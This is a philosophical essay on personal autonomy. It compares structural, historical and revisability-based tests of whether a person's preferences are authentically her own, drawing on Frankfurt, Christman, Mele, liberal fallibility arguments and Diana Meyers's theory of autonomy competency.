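# Judging Preferences by the Ability to Revise Them, Not by Their Origins

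## What a test of authentic preference is, and why origins seemed to matter

An authentic preference is one that counts as a person's own, so that she governs herself when she acts on it. The idea belongs to the philosophy of personal autonomy, which concerns what it takes to decide for oneself how to live. "Preference" here covers any lasting desire, value, aim or commitment that moves a person; philosophers often call this a "pro-attitude". Since the 1970s, they have proposed many tests for telling authentic preferences from the rest. Most of these tests depend on either how a person's attitudes fit together or how she acquired them. Some philosophers, including Diana Meyers, Richard Arneson and Steven Weimer, also give weight to whether she can go on questioning the preference. This power of revision, or the preference's revisability, is her ability to notice reasons against the preference,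 judge them soundly, and change the preference accordingly.

### What the tests are for

Almost any judgement about how well someone's life is going, or about what others owe her, assumes that her preferences are in some important sense her own. John Christman (1991) starts from this point in *Autonomy and Personal History* and adds that political freedom depends on it too. Leaving people free to act on their desires matters, he argues, because those desires express their self-government. Parents, schools, friends and luck shape what each of us wants, so an authentic preference cannot be one free of influence. A test of authenticity has to separate the influences that leave a preference one's own from those that do not.

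One use of such a test is to settle whose wishes carry authority. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who began the modern discussion, wanted to know which choices deserve protection from paternalism, meaning interference for a person's own good. They answered that a choice deserves this protection when it is rooted in the person's values and commitments. A choice she makes out of weakness, against her better judgement, has less claim to it.

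The other use is to identify influences that wrong a person. Christman observes that hypnosis and subliminal messages change what people prefer to do without stopping them from doing anything. That makes these influences awkward cases for anyone who thinks of freedom as the absence of obstacles. The victim does what she wants, so any complaint on her behalf has to be about her preference. A single test may not serve both uses, since a preference might deserve respect now even though someone wronged her in producing it.

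### One preference, three tests

Suppose a woman wants to go on running the bakery that her parents left her. A structural test depends only on how her present attitudes fit together. If she is proud of the bakery, is glad to be the sort of person who wants to run it, and has other plans that depend on it, her preference passes. An origin-based, or historical, test depends at least partly on how the preference came about. If her parents frightened her out of every other ambition when she was a child, that counts heavily against the preference on most such tests, whatever she now feels about it. A forward-looking test depends on what she can still do about the preference. Suppose a doctor tells her that flour dust is damaging her lungs. Her preference passes, however it came about, if she can take in the news, weigh it fairly, and let the wish go when the reasons favor doing so.

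The choice of test therefore matters to anyone deciding whether to defer to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of the parallel debate about free will, compares structural properties to weight and shape, which an object has at a given moment however it came to have them. Historical properties are more like being a sunburn or a genuine dollar bill, since a burn is only a sunburn if the sun caused it, and even a perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit. Revisability is more like the fragility of a glass than like either of these. Fragility is a fact about what would happen to the glass if it were struck, and we can establish it without knowing the glass's history.

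Philosophers often classify theories of autonomy only by whether they include a person's history. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) calls a theory "internalist" if it makes autonomy depend entirely on a person's present mental structure, in which he includes her capacities for self-control. Most of what a forward-looking test requires would therefore count as internalist. The best-known argument for origins, discussed below, is an argument against all internalist theories.

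### Frankfurt's test and the problem of implanted endorsement

Frankfurt gave the most influential structural test in 1971, in an essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act her "will", and he calls her wanting a particular desire to be her will a "second-order volition". Will and second-order volition matter more than second-order desire alone. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wishing to take it. He has a second-order desire, but he does not want the craving to be his will.

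Three addicts with the same irresistible craving show how the test works. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, so when he takes the drug he can intelligibly say that a force other than his own made him do it. The wanton addict has no view on which of his desires should win. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. Because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not, Frankfurt denies that his will is free. But Frankfurt says he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he has made the craving his own by endorsing it. He would be a doubtful case at best on a forward-looking test.

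Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. Dworkin developed a similar account of autonomy, and later writers treat endorsement by a higher-order attitude as a general test of which desires are one's own. This test met two objections. The first is that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person really wants unless a third-order desire backs it, which would then need backing itself. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment ends this regress, because a person who identifies with a desire without reservation has no further question to settle.

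The second objection concerns where the endorsement came from. In his introduction to the collection, Watson wonders whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. Their society conditions them to want the lives they lead, and it could also condition them to be glad that they want them. Similarly, a hypnotist who can plant a desire can also plant approval of it.

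Demanding more structure does not help. Some philosophers require a person's desires, standards and highest principles to form an integrated whole in which no level has priority. Christman replies that manipulation can produce such a whole too, and that someone could coherently manipulate an entire life just as he could a single set of desires. Robert Young suggested that a preference is a person's own if she still identifies with it after learning how she came to have it. Christman answers that strong enough conditioning would make her identify with it even then.

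Frankfurt accepted this consequence in a reply to critics, which Cyr quotes at length in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*. He allowed that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and held that she would then be morally responsible for what she did when acting from that character, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. If natural forces can shape a person without making her choices any less hers, it is hard to see why another person's designs should be different.

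### The psychological twins

Many philosophers cannot accept that conclusion, and a case in Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) best explains why. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth, who knows nothing of this, wakes up with a remarkable enthusiasm for philosophy. She assumes she had grown stale in her old life, reflects carefully, and wholeheartedly approves of the change.

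Ann and Beth are now psychological twins in the relevant respects, though their pasts differ. Historical theorists, as Weimer presents their argument, use such cases to show that autonomy cannot depend on present mental structure alone, since the twins share the same present mental structure but only one of them holds her values autonomously.

One of two ways to resist the argument is to deny, as Frankfurt would, that the twins differ in autonomy at all. Cyr offers a weaker version of this denial, about moral responsibility. He discusses a later case of Mele's in which manipulators replace a kind woman's values overnight with those of a man who has trained himself to enjoy killing, and she kills a neighbour the next day. Cyr holds that she can be responsible for the killing, but less so than the man would be, because she has the character she acts from entirely by luck, and luck reduces control.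 On this view, history affects how responsible someone is but does not settle whether she is responsible. If the same holds for authenticity, Beth's new zeal is her own, but less fully than Ann's is. This position is coherent, but it offers little help to a friend who has to decide whether to respect Beth's zeal or try to undo it.

The other way to resist the argument is to deny that the twins match. David Shoemaker suggests that victims of mind control currently lack the ability to reflect critically on the implanted attitudes and alter them. Weimer doubts that they must lack it. A manipulator can leave that ability intact and make the new values so central to his victim's identity that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom questions them.

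The twins argument also applies to purely forward-looking tests. If Beth has the same abilities as Ann, as well as the same desires, such a test must give both women the same verdict, just as Frankfurt's does. Anyone who is certain that Beth's zeal is not her own therefore has a reason to want the test to consider origins.

### Two origin-based tests

Christman's 1991 test puts the person's own attitude to her history at the centre. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reproduces its conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

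1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection in the first condition is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The second half of the first condition is needed in many cases because people rarely watch their own desires forming. Christman's standard for "minimally rational" is modest: a person's beliefs must not be manifestly inconsistent, and their preferences must not be circular. Beth fails the test because her earlier self would certainly have resisted the brainwashing had she known of it. The baker's case depends on the details. Perhaps she would not have resisted her parents' pressure, but if that is only because fear kept her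 from thinking about it, her preference fails the second condition.

Christman does not list forbidden processes. He argues that for any process a critic names, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way, and then the process expresses her self-government. This leaves the judgment to the person rather than to outside experts. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a difficulty with someone who endorses a desire but rejects the means by which others forced it on her. For example, a violinist may love playing and still resent the bullying that taught her to play. Because Christman's conditions concern the process, they count against her love of playing even though she has no wish to disown it.

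Mele points out that Christman's test also demands rationality only in past reflection, actual or hypothetical, so a preference that once passed would keep passing for as long as it lasted. Mele proposed a separate condition for keeping a preference, and Christman later moved to a test of whether a person would feel alienated from the preference on reflection.

Mele's historical test in *Autonomous Agents* also depends on the person's present abilities. A person has a preference autonomously only if she has it authentically, and she does not have it authentically if she is, in Mele's special sense, compelled to have it. The two main clauses of his condition for compulsion, which Weimer quotes, are that she came to have the preference in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and that the bypassing "issues in" her being practically unable to shed it.

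A process bypasses someone's capacities if it produces a preference in her without engaging them. These capacities, which may be quite modest, include her abilities to assess and revise her values rationally and to identify with values on the basis of informed, critical reflection. Brainwashing bypasses them, unlike a good argument, which engages them. A preference is practically unsheddable during some period if her psychological constitution prevents her from voluntarily bringing about the conditions that would enable her to shed it, and those conditions will not arise on their own. The period matters because someone who cannot drop a value this afternoon might be able to after a year of therapy.

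Mele adds two qualifications. Bypassing does not count if the person arranged or performed it herself, as when she pays a hypnotist to give her a distaste for cigarettes. The condition also does not apply if she has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the preference. Those attitudes do not count if they are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she did not ask for, because otherwise a manipulator could escape the condition by planting supporting values along with the main one.

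Because the condition requires both clauses, a history of bypassing is not enough to make a preference compelled. Suppose a hypnotist planted the baker's wish to keep the bakery. She is compelled to have it if she cannot get rid of it and nothing in her earlier outlook supported it. If she could drop it tomorrow by thinking it over, she is not compelled, even though the hypnotist did the same thing to her. A devoted parent who could not stop caring about his children is not compelled either, if his devotion grew in the ordinary way. Mele's test is usually classed as historical, but it is already half forward-looking, because a planted preference that a person can still shed is not compelled and may yet be hers.

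His example of an imaginary being called Athena supports the same conclusion. As Mele (2025) recalls in *Moral Responsibility*, Athena comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and a robust ability to shed any of them, so she has no history as an agent. Mele is not sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees nothing to stop her, other things being equal, from possessing her values autonomously. He therefore requires only that a person's past not contain the wrong sort of episode.

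On moral responsibility, however, Mele now gives a person's past more weight than the compulsion condition did. He describes a man who was responsible for his own long-standing values, which ruled out even a desire to do a certain kind of thing. Manipulators then reverse those values without his consent, and he does a thing of that kind. Mele holds that the man is not responsible for doing it, even if he was able to do otherwise, when the only values that contributed to that ability were installed by the manipulators and were radically unlike those they had erased.

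## The case for judging preferences by the ability to revise them

The case of Ann and Beth suggests that a test of authenticity has to consider origins. Such a test needs a standard for good origins, and the most natural one is that the person produced the preference herself. Beth thought her old values through over many years, whereas brainwashers installed the new ones. But applying this standard to everyone has a consequence that almost nobody can accept.

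### The regress of self-creation

1. A preference is authentic only if the person formed it through choices or reflection that were authentically hers.
2. Choices and reflection are authentically hers only if they express preferences that were already authentic.
3. A newborn has no authentic preferences.
4. Therefore nobody ever has an authentic preference.

Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, develops a version of this paradox through an imaginary teenager called Hana, whose parents and community have always controlled her. She thinks of travelling or going to college to become her own person, but she would choose between them using values her parents and community gave her. If she set those values aside, she would have no basis for choosing. Her inborn temperament doesn't help, since she did not choose that either. She cannot become authentic gradually, because even the smallest authentic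 choice requires some authentic self to make it.

Mortimer avoids the problem by giving up the idea that a self is a single individual. If other people partly make up a child's self, the child can act authentically by relying on them. Most philosophers instead reject a premise. Joel Feinberg argued that people help create themselves, but never from nothing. A child shapes her character using the character she already has, which outside influences and her even less developed self produced, and so on back to infancy. Diana Meyers also rejects the ideal of a self free of socialization.

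Robert Noggle's *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) helps to explain why the first premise is tempting. Noggle compares addictions, phobias and implanted desires to a usurper, who takes power from within a state. They feel alien because they do not come from the person's own goals, values and beliefs. That is a reasonable complaint about an adult's craving, but a small child has no settled goals for a desire to come from. Noggle therefore denies that authenticity must extend back to the self's beginnings. A self has to start from materials it did not authorise, and a desire can usurp it only once it exists.

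A similar puzzle arises for adults. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, observes that if a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was, but if they do not, she changes and yet does not seem to have changed herself. Callard answers that values can depend on what they are leading towards. For example, someone who takes a music class before she can really appreciate music is acting for the sake of a value she is still acquiring. This account is forward-looking, but it concerns how people gain values, and someone could gain a value in this way without being able to give it up.

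Historical theorists have a good reply to the regress because they never required self-creation. Christman grants in *Autonomy and Personal History* that no person is self-made. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun 1999) defines authentic values partly as those whose causal history is free of influences such as coercion and manipulation. Mele's compulsion condition applies only to a preference that bypassed the person's capacities when it formed and that she cannot shed. An ordinary childhood can meet requirements like these.

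The reply is less convincing about very early childhood. A two-year-old can hardly assess or revise her values, so an adult who instils one has almost no capacities to bypass. If instilling a value at that age never counts as bypassing, a cult that drills its infants in obedience passes the test along with parents who teach kindness. If it always counts, we have to distinguish the cult from the parents by the other half of Mele's condition, whether the person can later shed the value, which concerns her abilities and not her past.

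Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers apply a forward-looking test to the standards, aims and habits of deliberation that adults instil in a child before she has any of her own. They count one of these as authentic if instilling it would not prevent the child from being morally responsible for what she later does, so none is authentic or inauthentic in itself. A disposition to tell the truth passes if she can later act on it or override it, but a terror of disobedience fails if it is so strong that she could never act against it, since responsibility requires some control over one's conduct. This explains how an upbringing can be innocent although the child had no say in it. But the proposal covers only these first values. Once the child has an outlook of her own, Haji and Cuypers return to origins and ask whether later changes came about through that outlook. Responsibility also differs from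 revisability, since we can fairly blame a man for a cruel act he could have avoided even if he could not have rid himself of the cruelty.

### Coming to own a preference that began badly

Suppose a man joins a church at nineteen because recruiters cut him off from his friends and frightened him with talk of damnation. At forty he reads the church's critics, talks to people who have left, spends a year away, and decides to go back. Many people would say that the faith is now his own. If they are right, a bad origin does not permanently disqualify a preference, because nothing he did at forty changed what happened when he was nineteen.

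Mortimer describes several ways people adopt as their own what others have imposed on them. Some gay people have reclaimed the slur "queer". Someone who at first sees a diagnosis of autism as a defect may come to cherish autism as part of who she is, even without deciding to. In an example Mortimer borrows from Iris Murdoch, a woman considers her daughter-in-law vulgar and juvenile, suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, and resolves to look again. After patient attention, she finds the younger woman refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful. Her new view reflects her own efforts more than the prejudices of her upbringing.

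A good origin does not guarantee self-government either. Weimer discusses Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful reflection, makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience directly. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the craving at once, but she cannot. Alice produced the craving herself, for her own reasons, yet she no longer governs herself in continuing to have it.

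In *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* (2011), Mikhail Valdman argues at length that how a person acquired her desires does not matter to her autonomy, though he agrees with historical theorists that her past dealings with them do. On his view, a desire is autonomous if and only if she has made it her own by deliberating about it and deciding that it is worth keeping and acting on, as the convert did at forty.

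Valdman's position shows that someone can reject judging preferences by their origins without accepting a forward-looking test. Suppose the convert has a brother who joined the church in the same way and is just as able to examine his faith, but has never done so. A forward-looking test gives the brothers the same verdict because they have the same ability, while Valdman's test passes only the one who has used it. The example lends Valdman some support, since the brother's faith is still much as the recruiters left it. But few people have ever deliberated about whether to go on loving their sisters or enjoying the sea, and it would be strange to conclude that these preferences are not theirs. Valdman's requirement seems right for preferences with a suspicious past and too demanding for the rest, but applying it only to the suspicious ones would bring origins back in as a reason for expecting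 more scrutiny.

Historical theorists can also question whether the convert's examination was independent. If he judged the church by standards it gave him, his approval adds little. Mortimer imagines Hana years later, after an abusive husband and his family have controlled every major step in her adult life. When she gets a chance to leave, she finds no values of her own to decide with, because she no longer holds the values of her younger self and her abusers shaped the ones she has now. So a person can later come to own a preference only if they have some basis for judging it that the original influence did not provide. The convert's year away and his talks with former members may have given him such a basis.

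### Origins that nobody can trace

Another argument is that an origin-based test of authenticity is of little use in deciding when to defer to someone's wishes, though people want such a test partly for that purpose. Using it requires knowing how a preference came about, and people cannot discover this for most preferences because the influences are too many and too diffuse.

Another of Mortimer's characters, Kai, shows how diffuse the influences can be. He grows up in a homophobic town, comes to embrace his attraction to men, and leaves to live openly as a gay man. Later he finds that the label does not quite fit his experience, and he notices that he inherited the concepts he would use to find a better one. His society still influenced him after he rebelled against it. Mortimer cites the historian David Halperin's argument that the category Kai adopted arose partly from nineteenth-century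 medicine, which treated homosexuality as a disorder. To apply Christman's 1991 test, we would have to ask whether Kai would have resisted the development of his self-understanding if he had attended to it, though it took decades and most of the people who contributed to it never met him.

This argument proves less than it may seem to. A preference's origin might matter even when nobody can detect it, just as a counterfeit banknote is still counterfeit when nobody can tell. Some origin-based tests are also easier to apply than Christman's. Mele's compulsion condition, for example, requires an episode of bypassing, which may leave evidence such as records of payments to brainwashers. Revisability is hard to establish too. If the baker keeps the bakery after hearing the doctor's warning, an observer may not be able to tell whether she weighed the news fairly and accepted the risk or couldn't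 take it in.

A friend can still gather evidence about the baker's present abilities by raising objections and seeing how she handles them, but most of the evidence about her childhood is gone. This is a practical reason to prefer a forward-looking test when deciding whether to respect her wishes. Judging whether her parents wronged her still requires finding out what they did.

### The argument from fallibility

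Even if all these objections to judging preferences by their origins succeeded, they would not show that we should judge them by revisability instead. The argument for revisability comes mainly from liberal political philosophy, and it starts from the fact that people can be wrong about what is worth wanting.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that everything respectable in human beings, intellectually and morally, comes from their ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He used this idea to defend free speech. He defended the freedom to live in unusual ways on similar grounds, arguing that people need to try different lives because they cannot know in advance which will make them happy.

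Buchanan's *Revisability and Rational Choice* (1975) makes the argument more general. It defends John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it or their own conception of the good, meaning their view of what is worth pursuing in life. Rawls assumed that they would want liberties, opportunities and income, since these are useful whatever one's aims. Critics replied that such goods suit some ways of life better than others. Buchanan answers that a rational person knows she may come to think her present ends mistaken, so she wants both the means to pursue them and the conditions in which she could discover the mistake and take up better ones.

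Buchanan distinguishes this from Mill's argument in a note. Mill held that people need liberty to discover what makes them happy, and that equal liberty for all maximizes social utility. Buchanan's argument does not depend on utilitarianism or on Mill's view that experience teaches us what is valuable. It also does not assume that people seek pleasure or their own advantage. A nun and a revolutionary may both have given up any thought of personal happiness, but each could still be devoting her life to the wrong thing.

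Rawls later held that citizens have two "moral powers", a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. He gave the second power two roles. It is a means to a good life, because nobody has a guarantee that her present way of life needs no revision. Using it can also be part of a good life, because people may want to understand why their ends are worth having and to make them their own instead of accepting them ready-made. This second role brings the liberal argument closest to a claim about authenticity, but Rawls did not think that making ends one's own required originality. Someone can affirm the religious tradition she grew up in if she finds as an adult that it withstands her own reasoning and fits her deepest attachments.

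In 1989, Will Kymlicka started from the premise that people want a life that is actually good, which may differ from the life they now believe to be good. They therefore need to be free to live by their beliefs about value and to question them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) quotes his conclusion that no cultural practice has authority "beyond individual judgement and possible rejection".

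Fallibility alone does not explain why a person should correct her own mistakes, since someone wiser could correct them for her. Mortimer describes a "perfect chooser" who always knows which option would maximise your expected utility and tells you through a hidden earpiece. You would stop making mistakes about whom to marry or whether to have children, but you would hardly be engaged in your own life. Kymlicka addresses this with the "endorsement constraint", which holds that a value can be valid for a person only if she endorses it or reasonably could. Perfectionists, who hold that some things are good for people whether or not they accept them, reject the constraint. They can agree that people are fallible and conclude that others should sometimes correct them.

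With the endorsement constraint in a fairly strong form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each person has an interest in living a life that is actually worth living, whatever she now prefers.
2. Any of her present preferences may be mistaken.
3. Replacing a mistaken preference makes her life better only if she comes to endorse the change by her own judgement.
4. Therefore she has a strong reason to want the ability to question and revise her preferences, however they began.

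Communitarian critics object that people cannot step back from all their attachments to judge them, since those attachments make them who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best liberal response is that piecemeal reflection is enough. A woman can question her marriage while taking her religion for granted, and question her religion later. Commitments that a person cannot revise even one at a time raise a further question about what the ability to revise consists of.

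### From a valuable ability to an authentic preference

The conclusion here is that the ability to revise a preference is worth having. A forward-looking test requires a different claim, that a preference is a person's own if she can revise it. Suppose a friend signs a man up for a gym without asking him, and he can cancel whenever he likes. The right to cancel is valuable to him, and if he doesn't use it, we may eventually be able to infer something about what he wants. But it doesn't follow that he is a member by choice on the first morning.

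Closing this gap requires a further premise, such as the claim that governing oneself means keeping one's preferences open to one's own correction. This premise has some appeal because it fits Rawls's believer, who did not choose her tradition, and explains why Alice's craving stopped being hers to govern. But if Beth can revise her zeal as well as Ann can revise hers, anyone who thinks Beth's zeal belongs to the brainwashers will reject the premise. The fallibility argument cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every step of it.

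The argument also allows that origins matter. If the point of revisability is to correct mistakes, a person needs evidence about which of her preferences are likely to be mistaken, and how she acquired a preference is often good evidence. A woman who learns that an advertiser cultivated her anxiety about her skin has a reason to reexamine that anxiety. Beth attributes her new enthusiasm to having grown stale, and she would probably examine it differently if she knew what the dean had arranged.

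## Meyers: authenticity as the exercise of skills

In *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), Diana Meyers connects the ability to correct one's preferences with making them one's own. Without such a connection, the ability might be worth having but not make any preference one's own. On her account, people discover, define and direct themselves by using a set of skills, and a person's authentic self emerges as she uses them. The skills serve partly to correct mistakes, so someone who corrects her preferences well is also making them hers.

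Meyers's theory grew out of a problem she met in a seminar on liberal feminism (quoted in Charles, 2006, *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory*). What women say they want may be a product of their inferior position. Satisfying such desires seems to give in to injustice, but dismissing them shows disrespect for the women who have them. Meyers concluded that she needed to understand why we should take some desires more seriously than others.

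### No hidden self beneath socialization

In *Personale Autonomie ohne Transzendenz*, a revised German version of part of her book, Meyers (2013) rejects the view that we should take seriously only the desires that society did not put there. On this view, a free person acts from a core self untouched by socialization, the process by which families and societies shape what people want and believe. Meyers doubts that anyone could get free of social influence. She adds that a person who did would be stuck with whatever self was left, even if she had been born spiteful.

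The third reason Charles reports is that nobody can define or change a self that is simply there to be found. Charles doubts this is fair to every theory Meyers has in mind, since on Frankfurt's theory people can make a desire their own by identifying with it.

Meyers agrees that social influence can threaten autonomy and that people need some control over it, but she thinks this control comes from skills. Autonomous people can work out what they really want, need and value, act on the answer, and correct themselves if it was wrong. Meyers calls the skills that make this possible "autonomy competency". Like competence at cooking, it combines several skills, and people have it to different degrees.

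The authentic self consists of this competency and the traits, values and aims that develop through its use. It keeps changing, because what people do affects who they become. In an example from Charles, a man who takes a job at a daycare center will have to become more patient and more sensitive to children's feelings. If he dislikes the change, he can look for other work. Otherwise his new patience becomes part of the self he consults in later decisions.

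A person can have a stubborn trait that she dislikes and that is not part of her authentic self. But if she has autonomy competency, the traits she tacitly accepts are part of it. Meyers reasons that such a person would probably have noticed any serious fault and found a way to correct it, so we can presume that she is as she really wants to be, at least for now. This is the most forward-looking part of the theory. Unlike Valdman's test, it can explain how a woman's love for her sister can be her own even if she has never deliberated about it.

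### Martin and Sharon

Meyers builds the theory from a comparison of two imaginary people. Martin's father is a doctor, and his parents have always prepared him to become one too. They have taught him to feel deeply guilty when he disappoints them. At college he excels in the sciences and takes the easiest courses he can find in everything else. He goes on to his father's medical school, where the training wears him down and often seems like a series of pointless ordeals. It never occurs to him to examine these feelings, let alone reconsider his career. At forty he is a respected and wealthy surgeon.

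Sharon's father is a widowed tennis coach who hopes she will share his love of sport. He knows how easily parents can steer their children, so he is careful not to push her. She wins a tennis scholarship but arrives at college with no career in mind. Each term she asks herself which courses appeal to her, and whether to try one that doesn't or that might prove too hard. She gradually begins to find the rivalry among her teammates oppressive and to disapprove of her coaches' focus on winning. She weighs the money she could earn from tennis against her other interests, and asks the financial aid office how else she could pay for her studies. She then leaves the team and decides to become a physical therapist specializing in sports medicine.

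Meyers concludes that Sharon chose her career autonomously and Martin did not. Sharon's upbringing still influences her choice, since her father encouraged her love of sport and she is going to work with athletes, but she has tested what she wants against her experience. Martin may be doing what he wants, but nothing suggests it is what he *really* wants, because he has ignored his own reactions and never seriously considered anything else. Even his choice of courses protected his plan from scrutiny. He may still make autonomous decisions within his work, for example about how to treat a patient.

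### The skills and the mistakes they correct

Meyers discusses the skills at length in her 1989 book, and in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014) she lists seven kinds. Each helps people to avoid or correct a different sort of mistake:

- Introspection skills make people sensitive to their own feelings and desires, and help them judge how accurately they understand themselves. Martin feels that his training is a pointless ordeal but never asks what the feeling means.
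- Communication skills let people benefit from what others notice and know. Sharon might have overestimated the cost of leaving tennis if she had not asked about other funding.
- Memory skills bring relevant experience to mind, including other people's experience and what one has read. Someone who remembers how quickly she tired of her last office job is less likely to be carried away by an offer of another.
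- Imagination skills allow people to picture other things they could do and other people they could be. Martin cannot compare surgery with teaching if he never imagines himself as a teacher.
- Analytical and reasoning skills help people compare these possibilities. Sharon uses them when she weighs a professional player's income against her other interests.
- Self-nurturing skills keep people steady after setbacks, and confident that they can carry on if the direction of their life turns out to be misguided. Without them, a person may be unable to admit a mistake because the admission would crush her.
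- Volitional skills enable people to resist pressure to conform and to stick to their own values and goals. Sharon needs them when her coaches try to lure her back.

Together these skills cover all three parts of revisability. The first four help a person notice reasons against a preference, the fifth helps her judge them, and the last two help her change the preference and keep to the change. The skills also help her find out what she wants.

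Charles reproduces a list from Meyers's *Gender in the Mirror* (2002) that adds interpersonal skills for joining with others to change institutions. These skills matter because the fault sometimes lies in institutions rather than in a person's thinking. A woman may be right that every alternative to her present life is worse, because her society has left her no good ones.

### Single decisions and whole lives

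Meyers distinguishes two ways of directing oneself. In episodic self-direction, a person faces a particular situation, asks what she could do and what she really wants to do about it, and acts on her answer. Sharon does this when she chooses her courses each term. In programmatic self-direction, a person asks how she really wants to live, including what sort of person to be, which relationships to have, and which talents and interests to develop. Her answers, with some idea of how to put them into practice, make up her life plan.

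A life plan in this sense need not cover a whole lifetime. Meyers describes it as a mostly schematic and only partly articulated vision of a life worth living, and she thinks almost every healthy person has one. People can always revise their plans, dropping aims that do not survive closer examination and filling in the details of others when the time comes to act on them. Sharon, for example, might later decide to work with elderly people instead of athletes.

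Plans matter to Meyers partly because nobody can deliberate about everything. When the coaches invite Sharon back, she refuses without thinking it over again. Her refusals are still autonomous because they follow from a plan she worked out for herself, provided she stays alert to boredom and other signs that her inclinations have changed. Martin also acts on a plan, but this doesn't make his actions autonomous, because he took it from his parents and has ignored the signs that it doesn't suit him.

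Good decisions in particular situations do not guarantee a good plan. As Charles explains Meyers's argument, someone could be satisfied with each thing she does and still reject the overall course once she saw where it was leading. A person can also be autonomous in one area and have little autonomy elsewhere, as in Meyers's example of a clinically insane artist who controls little of his everyday life but expresses himself autonomously in his art. Meyers therefore treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Full autonomy requires a complete and well-coordinated set of skills and a plan that the person has examined.

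### Stanley and the aim of integration

Meyers explains what it is to use these skills successfully by their purpose, which she says is an integrated personality. She defends this view by describing people who lack one. One is Stanley, a social worker who is sometimes zealous about his job and at other times timid and negligent. His circumstances are much the same, and only his mood differs. He knows this about himself and accepts it, so he might seem to be a model of self-knowledge.

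Meyers replies that Stanley can only tolerate such opposed attitudes and cannot endorse both as expressing who he is. Suppose that when he is zealous he wants to rise to the top of his profession, and when he is timid he wants to get along with his colleagues, who dislike ambition. If the aims are incompatible, he is bound to frustrate one of them. If they are compatible, he has not yet found a way to achieve both. Either way, he isn't doing what he really wants.

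Perhaps Stanley values being unpredictable. Meyers allows that someone could choose this, although she thinks it is rare. But every action is compatible with unpredictability, so valuing it gives him no reason to do one thing rather than another today. Strangely, he then controls the general character of his life but not his daily activities.

Jennifer, a lawyer, has a different problem. She is ruthless with her colleagues and gentle with her family, and she doesn't realize how much these two sides of her differ. She therefore can't compare what she wants at work with what she wants at home. Meyers thinks people usually become divided in this way by adapting to social demands rather than by planning it.

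An integrated person can still behave very differently at a funeral and at a wedding. Meyers requires only that the person's main traits can combine in various ways, that she responds similarly to similar situations, and that she is broadly content with her traits. She need not be happy. Meyers imagines a painter, Maxine, who is humiliated by critics' mockery but cannot change her style without giving up her artistic integrity. Maxine is unhappy with her place in the world, not with herself, so her unhappiness is compatible with autonomy.

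Integration is desirable because self-directing people act on reasons, and reasons seldom stop applying from one moment to the next. Revision also depends on this stability. If Stanley resolves on Monday to stop neglecting his clients, but by Wednesday his reasons no longer motivate him, he has changed his mind twice without correcting anything.

Some feminist philosophers, including María Lugones, question whether people have the unified self that theories of autonomy seem to require. Someone who belongs to several oppressed groups may have conflicting preferences because her situation pulls her in different directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Meyers later revised her account of authenticity to accommodate this point. Her 1989 theory already partly allows for it because, as Charles notes, Meyers regards inner conflict as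 useful evidence of what a person really wants. Sharon learned from the conflict between her success at tennis and her dislike of the rivalry. But integration does not prove that someone has used the skills well, because she could also achieve it by ignoring whatever does not fit.

### Whether present skill is enough

Meyers thinks autonomy depends on whether someone has the skills to examine and change her preferences and successfully uses them. This is more demanding than a theory on which a preference is a person's own if she now has those skills. Meyers thinks it very likely that Martin is unable to redesign his plans, but she would also count mere unwillingness against him. In the 2014 chapter, she describes a woman who devotes great insight, creativity and tenacity to raising perfect children by other people's standards. However admirable the woman may be, she is not acting autonomously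 if she never asks whether this life expresses her own desires and values.

Meyers also gives some weight to history. She says we have good reason to regard a person's spontaneous behavior as autonomous if it fits a current life plan that the person chose autonomously and autonomously keeps in force. When Meyers calls Sharon's decision autonomous, she assumes that neither Sharon's father nor anyone else put undue pressure on Sharon.

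How much a person's history matters here depends on whether they can make up for a bad start. Suppose that at forty-five Martin takes a year off, faces his guilt about disappointing his parents, tries other work, and returns to surgery because he finds that he loves it. Meyers's theory does not commit her to saying that he has reconsidered too late. She includes an autonomous choice of plan in what would be sufficient for autonomous behavior, but she doesn't say that it is necessary. Her complaint about Martin is that he neither chose his plan autonomously nor ever reconsidered it. In a passage that Charles quotes, she says that we cannot presume a life plan to be autonomous until its owner has subjected it to autonomous scrutiny, and people can do that at any age.

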